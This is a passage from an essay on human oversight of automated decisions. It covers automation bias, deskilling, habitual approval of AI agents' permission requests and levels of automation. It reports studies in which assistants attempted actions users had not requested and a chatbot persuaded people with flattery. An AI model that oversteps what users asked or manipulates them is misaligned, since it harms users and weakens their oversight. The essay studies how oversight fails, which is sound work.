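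Some invented figures show how much an undercutting defeater can matter. Suppose half of all applicants earn too much to qualify, and the software recommends refusing 90 per cent of them, along with 10 per cent of those who do qualify. An applicant it recommends refusing then has a 90 per cent chance of earning too much. Among applicants who changed jobs, half also earn too much, and the software still recommends refusing 90 per cent of them, but double counting leads it to recommend refusing 60 per cent of those who qualify. If it recommends refusing someone in this group, the chance that she earns too much is only 60 per cent. Because the same share of job changers earn too much as of applicants overall, a job change alone is no evidence about whether an applicant does, but it should make the caseworker much less willing to rely on a recommendation to refuse her.

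A defeater is useless if nobody can reach it in time. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after its crew mistook the airliner for a military aircraft, killing 290 people. A log of commercial flights would have rebutted the identification, but the room was dark and the ship's sharp turns sent documents flying. A screen showed that the aircraft was climbing, whereas an attacker would have been descending, but that screen was far from the one on which the crew were following the flight path. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp blame the operators because this information was "readily available", but later say that it was too difficult to obtain in practice, which considerably weakens the case for blame. They are more lenient towards hiring managers who rely on AI scores of recorded interviews, because the managers rarely have time to watch the recordings.

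In a later paper on "operator contestability", Veluwenkamp and Buijsman (2025) say that to contest a system's output, an operator needs access to defeaters (reasons to doubt the output) and the authority and mental capacity to act on them. Jovchevski and colleagues recommend this approach as a remedy for excessive trust in automated systems.

This adds to the four conditions in several ways. It makes epistemic access more specific, because the caseworker needs reasons to doubt *this* refusal as well as a general understanding of the software. It also separates authority from causal power, since an employer can make it risky to press a button that works perfectly. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research on NarxCare, a system that advises American doctors on prescribing. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may get a reputation as "overprescribers" and even lose their licence, so they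 have little authority to depart from them, although they can physically write the prescription. Finally, it emphasises mental capacity, because weighing evidence takes effort that an exhausted or overloaded caseworker may be unable to make even if she is technically free to act.

Defeaters have limits. Someone has to anticipate an error before designing a warning about it, so the caseworker still depends on the arrangement as a whole. An undercutting defeater may also show that the software is unreliable without indicating the right decision, so she needs a way to pass the claim on for further investigation. Jovchevski and colleagues also acknowledge that people may start to ignore warnings or treat them as a formality if there are too many.

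### A floor and a ceiling

The working definition of reasonable agency requires enough understanding, time, power and freedom for others to fairly hold a person accountable for a decision. The four conditions and operator contestability make it possible to be more exact about this minimum. The caseworker should answer for a refusal only if she:

- can change it before it takes effect, without risking her career by doing so in good faith
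- can discover good reasons to doubt it, with the effort that her job normally requires
- has enough time, rest and attention to act on what she finds

Good intentions aren't part of the minimum needed to hold someone responsible, because a caseworker who refuses people out of spite should answer for that too. The department can still ask her for good intentions once it has given her the means to do the job. But if it pays her a bonus for every file she closes, it shares the blame when she stops caring about the claimants.

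The department should also ask only for what a competent person in her post could do. One basis for this limit is "ought implies can", a principle usually credited to Immanuel Kant, which holds that people have a duty to do something only if they are able to do it. If she can't see the earnings record, on her screen or any other way, she has no duty to notice what it contains.

The law of negligence is a useful guide to how hard someone should try, which the principle leaves open. Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person in the same circumstances. In the English case of *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man's haystack caught fire and burned down his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. Similarly, a caseworker can't excuse a careless refusal by saying that she did her best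 if a competent colleague would have done much better.

The two ideas can conflict when someone is new. English law holds even a learner driver to the standard of a competent driver, which makes sense if the aim is to compensate the victim. But a trainee caseworker may be unable to meet the standard of an experienced one, and it would be unfair to blame her for that. The department should answer for giving her the post before she was ready, unless she lied about her experience.

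The standard should also be competence rather than heroism. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had about 25 minutes before a missile might strike. After five minutes, he decided the alarm was probably false, partly because he thought a real first strike would involve more missiles, and he reported a malfunction. He was right, and Buijsman and Veluwenkamp call his case "particularly admirable". But people admire Petrov because many others might have acted differently, so a military command that depends on every officer acting as he did has designed the job badly.

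Both limits depend on the stakes. Changing an applicant's address requires little understanding, because the office can easily correct a mistake, while refusing someone a month's income requires much more. The department can also expect greater care over a refusal, such as an extra phone call or a second reading of the file. But higher stakes do not make people more capable, so once the caseworker is being as careful as a competent person can be, the department can raise the ceiling only by giving her more time, training, information or help.

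Sometimes a fair decision requires more than a competent person can do. For instance, a fair refusal might require someone to read the full record when nobody could do so properly in the time available. In that case, nobody in the post has reasonable agency over the decision, and the department has to change the job or answer for the refusals itself.

### Presence, full control and the feeling of being in charge

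It is not enough to require only that a person be present and approve each decision, because the Dutch officials met that standard. It is simpler, and easy to meet and check, but Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of human control if people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the agency to do so.

At the other extreme, a department could hold a caseworker responsible only when she has full control, meaning that she understands everything relevant and determines the outcome herself. This would protect her from unfair blame, but it would also excuse almost everyone, because caseworkers can't personally verify every fact in a case. They relied on employers' payslips and doctors' reports long before they had software, and still answered for what they did with them. Requiring full control is more attractive for irreversible decisions about life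 and death, but surgeons also depend on tests done by other people.

A third possibility is to ask people whether they feel in charge. The answer can be useful. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who feel accountable may pay closer attention, although they may also become more stressed. But people can feel in control when they are not, as in the muscle-stimulation experiments. Trying to give workers this feeling can also do harm. Sterz and colleagues note that people in badly designed jobs may overturn a system's outputs just to feel needed. A caseworker who does this could take a correct award away from a claimant.

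### What fits into 2.4 minutes

Suppose the caseworker has to decide 200 cases in an eight-hour day. Without breaks, she has 2.4 minutes for each. In that time, she could check that the letter matches the claim, compare the earnings total with one payslip and look for a warning. She couldn't read a long employment history, phone an employer and write down her reasons.

If a proper review takes twenty minutes, one caseworker can complete 24 a day, and the department would need nine caseworkers for 200 cases. It might prefer to keep one caseworker and add defeaters to her screen. But Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that defeaters add time to a decision. The table assumes that she needs ten minutes to resolve each warning.

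| Cases with a warning | Time spent on warnings | Time left for the other cases | Time for each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 480 minutes | 144 seconds |
| 20 | 200 minutes | 280 minutes | 93 seconds |
| 40 | 400 minutes | 80 minutes | 30 seconds |

With 48 warnings, she would have no time for the remaining 152 cases. The department therefore has to decide how strong a defeater must be before it appears as a warning. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that this threshold probably varies with the stakes. With a lower threshold, the caseworker catches more errors among the cases with warnings but is less able to answer for the rest.

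Working faster may make her decisions worse. In the experiment with pathologists, Jovchevski and colleagues report that time pressure did not make the experts follow wrong AI advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates got substantially worse. The experiment tested only one kind of medical estimate, so the effect on benefits decisions may differ.

When the caseworker gets twenty warnings a day, the department can reasonably expect her to investigate those cases properly. In other cases, it can expect her to notice an obvious mismatch and to refer a case that looks doubtful. It can't expect her to find errors that only the full record would reveal. If the software counts someone's wages twice without producing a warning, and nothing on her screen looks wrong, the department should answer for the resulting refusal.

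But a shortage of time doesn't excuse everything. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss reports that Israeli analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds approving a target generated by an AI system called Lavender during the war in Gaza. To the extent that the analysts had no time to verify targets, Jovchevski and colleagues attribute the wrongful deaths to misuse of the system rather than to automation bias. This is a better explanation, but it needn't excuse the analysts. An analyst who can't check a target, and knows it, is knowingly approving it unchecked, and when lives are at stake she should refuse if she can.

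The caseworker has a similar but weaker duty. Even in 2.4 minutes, she can recognise that she hasn't had time to review a case, and she can tell her manager that her approval doesn't mean she has reviewed it. If the manager tells her to carry on at the same speed, he should put his own name on the letters.

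## How human agency fails in practice and how the failure shows

A caseworker who knows she had no time to read a claim can tell her manager. But many people who supervise machines lose influence over the work without noticing, and their managers don't notice either, because the approvals keep arriving on schedule. Psychologists have studied several ways this happens. These failures have different causes and signs, so a department that has checked for one may still have the others.

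### The hardest tasks and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, examines the work of people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate what they can, partly because they consider operators unreliable. They leave the operator the tasks they couldn't automate, which are often the hardest, and expect her to take over when the machine fails. But skills fade without use, so an operator who works by hand only in emergencies faces the most difficult situations with the least practice. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the need for training, and that the most reliable systems may need the most training because their operators intervene so rarely.

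She also pointed out that the operators of her day had learned their work by running plants manually, and that later generations would not. A benefits department could easily overlook this. If it tests its software with caseworkers who spent ten years assessing claims on paper, it learns little about how the software will work for recruits who have only ever seen the summary.

Veitch, Dybvik and colleagues (2022) describe much the same arrangement at sea in *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems*. They interviewed nine designers and researchers and five navigators from two Norwegian car ferries, and observed the work on one of the ferries, which they call the *Korsvika*. It carries almost 600 passengers and can cross and dock at the press of a few buttons. "We are the backup if something happens," one navigator said. The automation can't avoid collisions, so a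 navigator has to look out for small boats and take over when one gets in the way.

The backup role was larger than the designers assumed. In rough weather, navigators switched to manual steering and took the waves at an angle, because passengers can fall when a ship rolls. No alarm prompts them to do this. The designers mostly thought of a takeover as a response to a warning. One of them said nobody yet knew how quickly operators could respond. He wanted to measure this so that regulators could approve a system that gave, for example, ten seconds' notice.

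### Out of the loop

Someone in a backup role may also lose track of what the machine is doing. Psychologists call this the out-of-the-loop performance problem, and it can affect even a person who is officially in the loop and approves every case. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) reports that affected operators struggle to detect errors, understand the system's current state and decide what to do next. Reduced vigilance and overconfidence in the system both contribute, but psychologists still understand the underlying mechanisms poorly.

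A person who keeps watching the task may still fail to intervene in time. Pagliari and colleagues cite a study in which an automated car's reminders got drivers to hold the wheel and look at the road, but the drivers still failed to stop the car from hitting an object. In another study, drivers using cruise control took significantly longer to brake in an emergency than drivers who controlled their own speed.

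The most serious examples come from air defence. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021) catalogues the automated features of 28 air defence systems and examines four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. It concludes that operators have moved from active control to passive supervision, and now have "minimal but impossibly complex roles". The machine does most of the finding and tracking of aircraft. The operator may then have only moments to decide whether it has identified one correctly, which requires understanding both the situation in the air and the system's weaknesses.

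Bode and Watts chose the four systems because they had failed, so the cases cannot show how often operators prevent a mistaken attack. They are better evidence of how the operator's role shrank. Militaries delegated one function after another to machines and came to regard whatever remained for the operator as appropriate, without any government deciding that a few seconds of supervision was enough. An office can shrink its staff's role in the same way, by introducing AI rankings one year, AI summaries the next and finished AI-written letters the year after.

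An observer can tell that an operator is out of the loop by asking her to explain the current case without looking at the screen. A caseworker who has followed a claim can say what the applicant earns and what would change the result, while one who is out of the loop can say only that the software recommended a refusal.

### Losing a skill

The two ferries differ in how much their crews still steer by hand. On the *Korsvika*, the automatic systems handle between 50 and 70 per cent of crossings. The crew steer manually at least twice per shift to keep the skill, and the shipowner has written this practice into its procedures. One navigator said that after many automatic crossings he has to steer a couple of times "to get the feel of it again". On the other ferry, nearly every crossing is automatic, and a navigator told Veitch and colleagues that he had stopped steering manually a year and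 a half earlier. He said the crew might still occasionally steer when the ferry had to carry an ambulance. If so, they return to manual steering when a passenger's life may depend on it, which is the danger Bainbridge warned about.

These are five people's impressions, and nobody tested how well they steered. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) measured performance. Four Polish clinics had introduced software that highlights possible growths in the bowel during a colonoscopy. Doctors then did some colonoscopies with the software and some without it. The study compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with unassisted ones from the three months after. It covered 1,443 patients and 19 experienced doctors.

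The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before the software arrived and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. That drop is large enough to matter to patients, because doctors remove adenomas to prevent cancer.

The study can't establish that the software caused the drop because it had no comparison group of clinics that never adopted the software. Something else that changed over those months, such as the doctors' workload, could be responsible. The patients may also have differed, for example if doctors tended to use the software for those they considered more likely to have adenomas, which would have left fewer adenomas to find in the unassisted examinations. Even if the software did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost a skill. They might have searched less carefully because they were used to the software pointing out growths,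 and that habit could disappear within days of practice. A randomised trial that followed the same doctors for longer could help separate these explanations.

Whatever its cause, this kind of decline shows only when people work without the machine. A clinic that always used the software would never have found it. The benefits department could record excellent results for years and discover the problem only when the software fails. One early sign is how long it has been since each caseworker last decided a claim from the original documents.

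### Following wrong advice

People can also perform badly while the machine is running, if they follow its mistakes. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the errors caused by automation bias into two types. An error of commission is following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. For example, a caseworker might refuse a claim on the system's advice although a payslip in front of her shows that the applicant qualifies. An error of omission is failing to act because the system didn't prompt it, as when she misses an obvious mismatch because no warning appeared.

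According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow a system's incorrect advice because they overlook signs of an error or believe that the system's judgement is better than their own. A preference for mental shortcuts strongly predicts this tendency. In a randomised experiment described in the report, 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, and people with a favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer. A form that lets caseworkers accept a system's refusal with one click but requires a written explanation to overturn it therefore probably encourages them to accept mistakes.

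Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

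| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The effect may differ in size in a hospital, because the researchers made up the suggestions and no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a similar effect in a simulation with 223 health professionals, who were significantly less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and showing them visual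 explanations did not remove the effect.

Language models add a further difficulty because they can argue for their answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others. The researchers then measured how often the chatbot persuaded participants.

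When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the chatbot that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and the one that had always been wrong 21 per cent. Without this feedback, the reliable chatbot persuaded them 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the reliable chatbot's good record gave it no advantage. People began by trusting the chatbots and became more cautious only when they saw evidence of mistakes. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

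The researchers deliberately chose confusing questions. In a preliminary test, students got 47 per cent of them right, slightly worse than guessing between the two options. It makes sense to listen to advice on such questions. A caseworker who knows the benefits rules should be harder to mislead, but she also works without feedback. If applicants appeal to a different team and nobody tells her the results, she may keep trusting software that is regularly wrong about people who change jobs.

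Not every study finds automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of it in nine of the studies it collected and none in four. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies without the bias observed experts working in their own field. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias may come from participants who had no incentive to check the system's output. This is a reasonable warning about experiments that use such participants, but it can't explain the bias found among the radiologists, who were experts doing a familiar task.

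Training may matter as well as incentives. In a simulation that gave radiology residents risk estimates from a language model, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found much less automation bias among those with more training. The simulation had only about 20 participants, so the estimate is uncertain.

The clearest sign of automation bias is that people's mistakes match the machine's. Two caseworkers who wrongly refuse applicants for unrelated reasons may be careless, but if both make mistakes on the same claims as the software, and did not do so before it was introduced, they are probably following it.

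### Rejecting correct advice

A department that worries only about automation bias might make decisions worse by encouraging its staff to disagree with the software more often. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes in its forecasts became less willing to use it, even when it was more accurate than a human forecaster. Psychologists call this "algorithm aversion". Such underreliance "harms human-AI collaboration more than overreliance" in medical imaging, according to the title of a 2024 preprint by Gaube and others.

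*Human oversight of AI*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, explains why it is difficult to strike the right balance between relying on an AI and overriding it. Its hypothetical example is an AI tool that diagnoses 90 per cent of patients correctly, supervised by doctors who would be right about 80 per cent of them. The tool is wrong about some patients whom a doctor would diagnose correctly, but the doctor has to work out which ones, and she can't assume the tool is wrong whenever she disagrees with it.

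An operator who can't tell when the software is wrong can make decisions worse by overriding it. Suppose the benefits software is right about 90 claims out of 100, and a caseworker who wants to show her independence overturns ten recommendations at random. On average, she corrects one mistake and spoils nine correct recommendations, which leaves 82 claims decided correctly. Her manager would see that she overturns ten per cent of recommendations, the same as the software's error rate, and might take this as a sign of good judgement.

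How often someone overrides a system is very weak evidence of how well they judge its recommendations. A caseworker who overturns three recommendations and is right each time is doing better than one who overturns twenty and is right about five. To recognise underreliance, an observer needs to know how the overturned cases should have been decided. One warning sign is a burst of overrides just after the software has made a conspicuous mistake, especially if they involve claims unlike the one it got wrong.

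### Feeling in control

People can't reliably feel themselves losing influence. Psychologists use the term "sense of agency" for a person's feeling that she causes and controls her actions and their effects. They often measure it by asking people to rate how far they caused an outcome. These ratings are simple to collect, but people may give the answer they think they should.

The other common method uses judgements of time. In an experiment by Patrick Haggard and colleagues (2002), participants watched a fast-moving clock hand, pressed a key whenever they liked and heard a tone a quarter of a second later. They then reported where the hand had been when they pressed the key or heard the tone. They judged the key press and the tone to be closer together than they were. When magnetic stimulation of the brain made a participant's finger twitch instead, the twitch and the tone seemed further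 apart. Researchers therefore treat a shorter judged interval as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. Marc Buehner disputed this in 2012, arguing that events seem closer together whenever people believe that one caused the other, even if they did nothing themselves.

Automation often weakens the feeling of agency. Pagliari and colleagues describe a flight simulator experiment in which people used different levels of autopilot to avoid a conflict with another aircraft. The more the autopilot did, the less the participants felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. Having less choice has a similar effect. People who obeyed an order felt less agency than people who chose freely, and those who gave the orders also felt less than when they acted themselves. If software recommends refusals and a caseworker confirms them on a manager's instructions, perhaps neither of them will feel that the decisions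 are theirs.

A weak sense of agency can affect the work itself. Pagliari and colleagues cite evidence that people pay more attention to events they feel they control, and monitor the consequences of their actions less closely when their sense of agency is weak. An operator who feels that she makes no difference may therefore become worse at noticing when she should intervene. The change may show in how she speaks, for example if she begins to say "the system refused him" about refusal letters she approved.

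But automation can also strengthen people's sense of agency while reducing their control. In one game, players moved a dot on a screen, and a computer assistant ignored their incorrect commands. When the game's slow response made it hard to play, the assistant increased their sense of agency because the dot went where they wanted.

Pagliari and colleagues note that an illusion of control may keep an operator engaged, and that creating one deliberately raises ethical questions. The illusion would also be risky for the caseworker, because she would be more willing to accept blame for refusals she couldn't have changed and less likely to complain that her reject button didn't work. A survey of how staff feel is useful mainly when someone compares the answers with what staff can actually change.

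### Approving by habit

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as editing files or booking travel, may ask for permission dozens of times a day, and most of their requests are harmless. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, only 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, while 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. These figures probably understate the problem, since people are reluctant to describe themselves as careless.

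Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of permission requests. In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and the researchers replaced one ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after testers had seen 50 or more requests.

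There are two reasons to treat these numbers cautiously. Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The testers also knew they were in a test environment, where a dangerous command could not damage their own work. The decline over the session is more informative than the overall figure, because the testers had little at stake throughout.

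The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they evidently don't approve everything they see. Programmers can judge a plan as one understandable choice about the whole task, whereas a permission request interrupts them with a single command among many.

People without a technical background have similar difficulties. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied each action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. The third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private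 data. The table lists some of the excessive actions and how often people approved them when the assistant asked.

| Action nobody had requested | Approved every action | Automated review first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
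| All seven excessive actions | 40% | 46% | 67% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, about 20 percentage points less than the group that decided everything case by case. Their rules rarely settled anything, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140. They then approved most of what the assistant asked for. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, participants had clicked to allow 133.

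Some of these approvals may have been sensible, since a traveller might be glad to have someone confirm her flight. The comparison between groups is also imperfect. The last column leaves out some of the most cautious participants, because people who had chosen "never" for an action didn't receive a request about it. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, which weakens the randomisation. Still, all three groups reported a high level of control despite differing in how much they prevented.

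A high approval rate doesn't prove that anyone is careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, an attentive person should approve 97 of them. Some users also supervise in ways other than approving each action. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often when something looks unusual. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2 per cent of practitioners said they step in while the agent is working, and 52.3 per cent said they check the result afterwards. These methods suit programmers, who can usually restore an earlier version of their files. They would suit the benefits office less well, because a claimant may already have missed a rent payment by the time someone checks.

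Habitual approval shows more clearly in how a person's decision times and rejections vary. An attentive caseworker takes longer over a complicated claim than a simple one, and rejects roughly as many bad recommendations at four o'clock as at ten. If she spends six seconds on every claim and rejects fewer recommendations as the afternoon goes on, she is probably approving them out of habit.

### Oversight that lends approval to a bad system

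So far, the danger has been that a person fails to improve a machine's decisions. Ben Green argues that her presence can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument runs as follows:

1. The policies permit governments to use controversial algorithms as long as a person supervises them.
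2. The evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect, such as reliably spotting mistakes.
3. The policies therefore make faulty algorithms seem acceptable without fixing them, and help agencies and vendors to avoid accountability.

On this view, the caseworker may become a moral crumple zone, taking the blame after a failure, but she also makes the software easier to introduce. A minister who would never defend automatic refusals can tell the public that a trained official makes every decision.

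In-Mind reports that people are more comfortable with AI in high-stakes decisions when a human takes part, although there is only limited evidence that the human reduces the risks. For example, patients may assume that a doctor who approves an AI diagnosis can explain or change it, even if she can do neither. They would then trust the diagnosis more, although it would be no more accurate.

The second step of Green's argument is the easiest to challenge, because some operators do catch errors. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where software scores the risk to a child and staff decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made the software miscalculate some scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation if the score behind it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's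 permission to override it.

Unlike most of the laboratory experiments, this evidence comes from real work with real consequences. But it comes from only one office, and the errors arose from a fault rather than a flaw in the software's design. The staff were also well placed to notice errors, because they had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score. The Dutch tax officials who checked applications for fraud saw only the algorithm's verdict.

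The hotline is therefore a counterexample to the claim that people can never oversee an algorithm, but much of Green's criticism still holds. Both the hotline and the tax agency would satisfy a policy that requires only that a person make the final decision.

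## Deciding which decisions a person should make

Because approval easily becomes a habit, a department might give the caseworker fewer decisions and more time for each. It then has to choose which decisions the caseworker should make. Engineers faced this choice with other machines long before modern AI, and they usually describe the options as levels of automation.

### Levels of automation

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how operators could control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Their scale of ten levels is still influential, and later writers usually give it in roughly this form:

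| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if she asks |
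| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts regardless of the person |

The caseworker who approves each letter with a click is at level 5. If refusals went out at five o'clock unless she stopped them, she would be at level 6. Payments are at level 7, because the software makes them overnight and reports them in the morning.

A single level of automation describes her job poorly, because the software has already collected the payslips and added up the wages before it recommends anything. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different level, so the department could let the software keep collecting payslips but stop it from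 recommending refusals. Parasuraman and colleagues would judge such a choice mainly by its effects on the person's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and skills, and then by factors such as the machine's reliability and the consequences of its mistakes.

Shneiderman (2020) objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that the ten levels place human control and automation at opposite ends of one line, as if more of one always meant less of the other. He puts them on separate axes, because a system can have a lot of both. A surgical robot, for example, is highly automated, yet it gives a surgeon finer control over cuts in hard-to-reach places. Some tasks call for only one. An airbag needs full automation because it has to open before anyone could approve it, while playing the piano is left to human control because people want to do it themselves.

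Too much automation or too much human control can be dangerous. The designers of the Boeing 737 MAX believed that one of its automatic systems could not fail, so the manual didn't describe it and pilots weren't trained to switch it off. Shneiderman also welcomes some devices that limit human control, such as those that prevent a train driver from taking a curve too fast or a drunk driver from starting a car.

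Even Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. Wickens, his co-author on the four-function model, still defends the approach, arguing in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017) that simplifying or elaborating the model can answer some of the doubts about its use in design.

Shneiderman is right about tools, but the surgeon and the robot can both have a large role because they do different things. She decides where to cut, and the robot makes the movement more precise. When a person and a machine answer the same question, giving one a larger role leaves the other with a smaller one. If the caseworker thinks an applicant qualifies and the software calculates that she earns too much, the department can act on only one of those conclusions. It should therefore divide a claim into separate questions, such as what the applicant earned and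 whether she had a good reason for missing an appointment, and decide who settles each.

### When a person improves accuracy

The caseworker and the software might answer a question better together than either would alone, which is one reason to involve her. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this idea by pooling 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. To compare studies that scored performance differently, the analysis used Hedges' *g*, which expresses the difference between two averages as a number of standard deviations.

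On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The results varied widely between kinds of experiment:

| Kind of experiment | The combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or an image | +0.19, not reliably different from zero |
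| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the last two rows with work by Cabrera and others, who used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were 81 per cent accurate, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. The results probably differ because people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement over the AI's. Showing participants explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

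In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as the caseworker does. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better than people do. Only three experiments tried a fixed division of subtasks, and their average gain (*g* = 0.22) could easily be due to chance.

The experiments tested systems that are now several years old. As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, and a human reviewer will find it harder to add anything. The analysis also left out tasks that a person or an AI can do only with the other's help, so it provides little evidence about a claim that requires both reading a long earnings record and phoning an employer.

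People might also do better if they could learn from their mistakes. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers. In the typical experiment, participants had one session, no practice and no feedback on which of their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback.

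When participants received both feedback and explanations of the AI's output, the human and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.30), although this estimate is uncertain. When participants received explanations but no feedback, the pair did worse than the better of the two (*g* = −0.31). No experiment varied only the feedback, so other differences between the studies might explain the gap. Still, a department should tell caseworkers the results of appeals before it concludes that they can't improve on the software.

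### Oversight as signal detection

An overall accuracy score doesn't show why a caseworker helps or harms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) analyses oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people distinguish a signal from background noise. In oversight, the signal is a wrong output. The overseer can catch it or miss it, and can also raise a false alarm by overriding a correct output.

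The theory separates her *sensitivity*, which is how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from her *response bias*, which is how readily she overrides. Let H be the share of wrong outputs that she overrides, and F the share of right outputs that she overrides. In the simplest version of the theory, which *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* uses to study why people miss things in plain view, sensitivity is:

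d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. If she overrides wrong and right outputs equally often, d′ is zero and she can't tell them apart.

The table uses invented figures for three caseworkers with the same sensitivity, a d′ of 1.5. Each reviews 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong.

| When she overrides | H | F | Errors corrected | Correct outputs spoiled | Correct after review |
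|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only on strong evidence | 20% | 1% | 10 | 9 | 951 |
| On moderate evidence | 60% | 11% | 30 | 101 | 879 |
| On slight suspicion | 80% | 26% | 40 | 242 | 748 |

The software alone would get 950 cases right, and only the most cautious caseworker does better, by one case. A manager who counted only the errors each caseworker caught would praise the one with the worst overall results.

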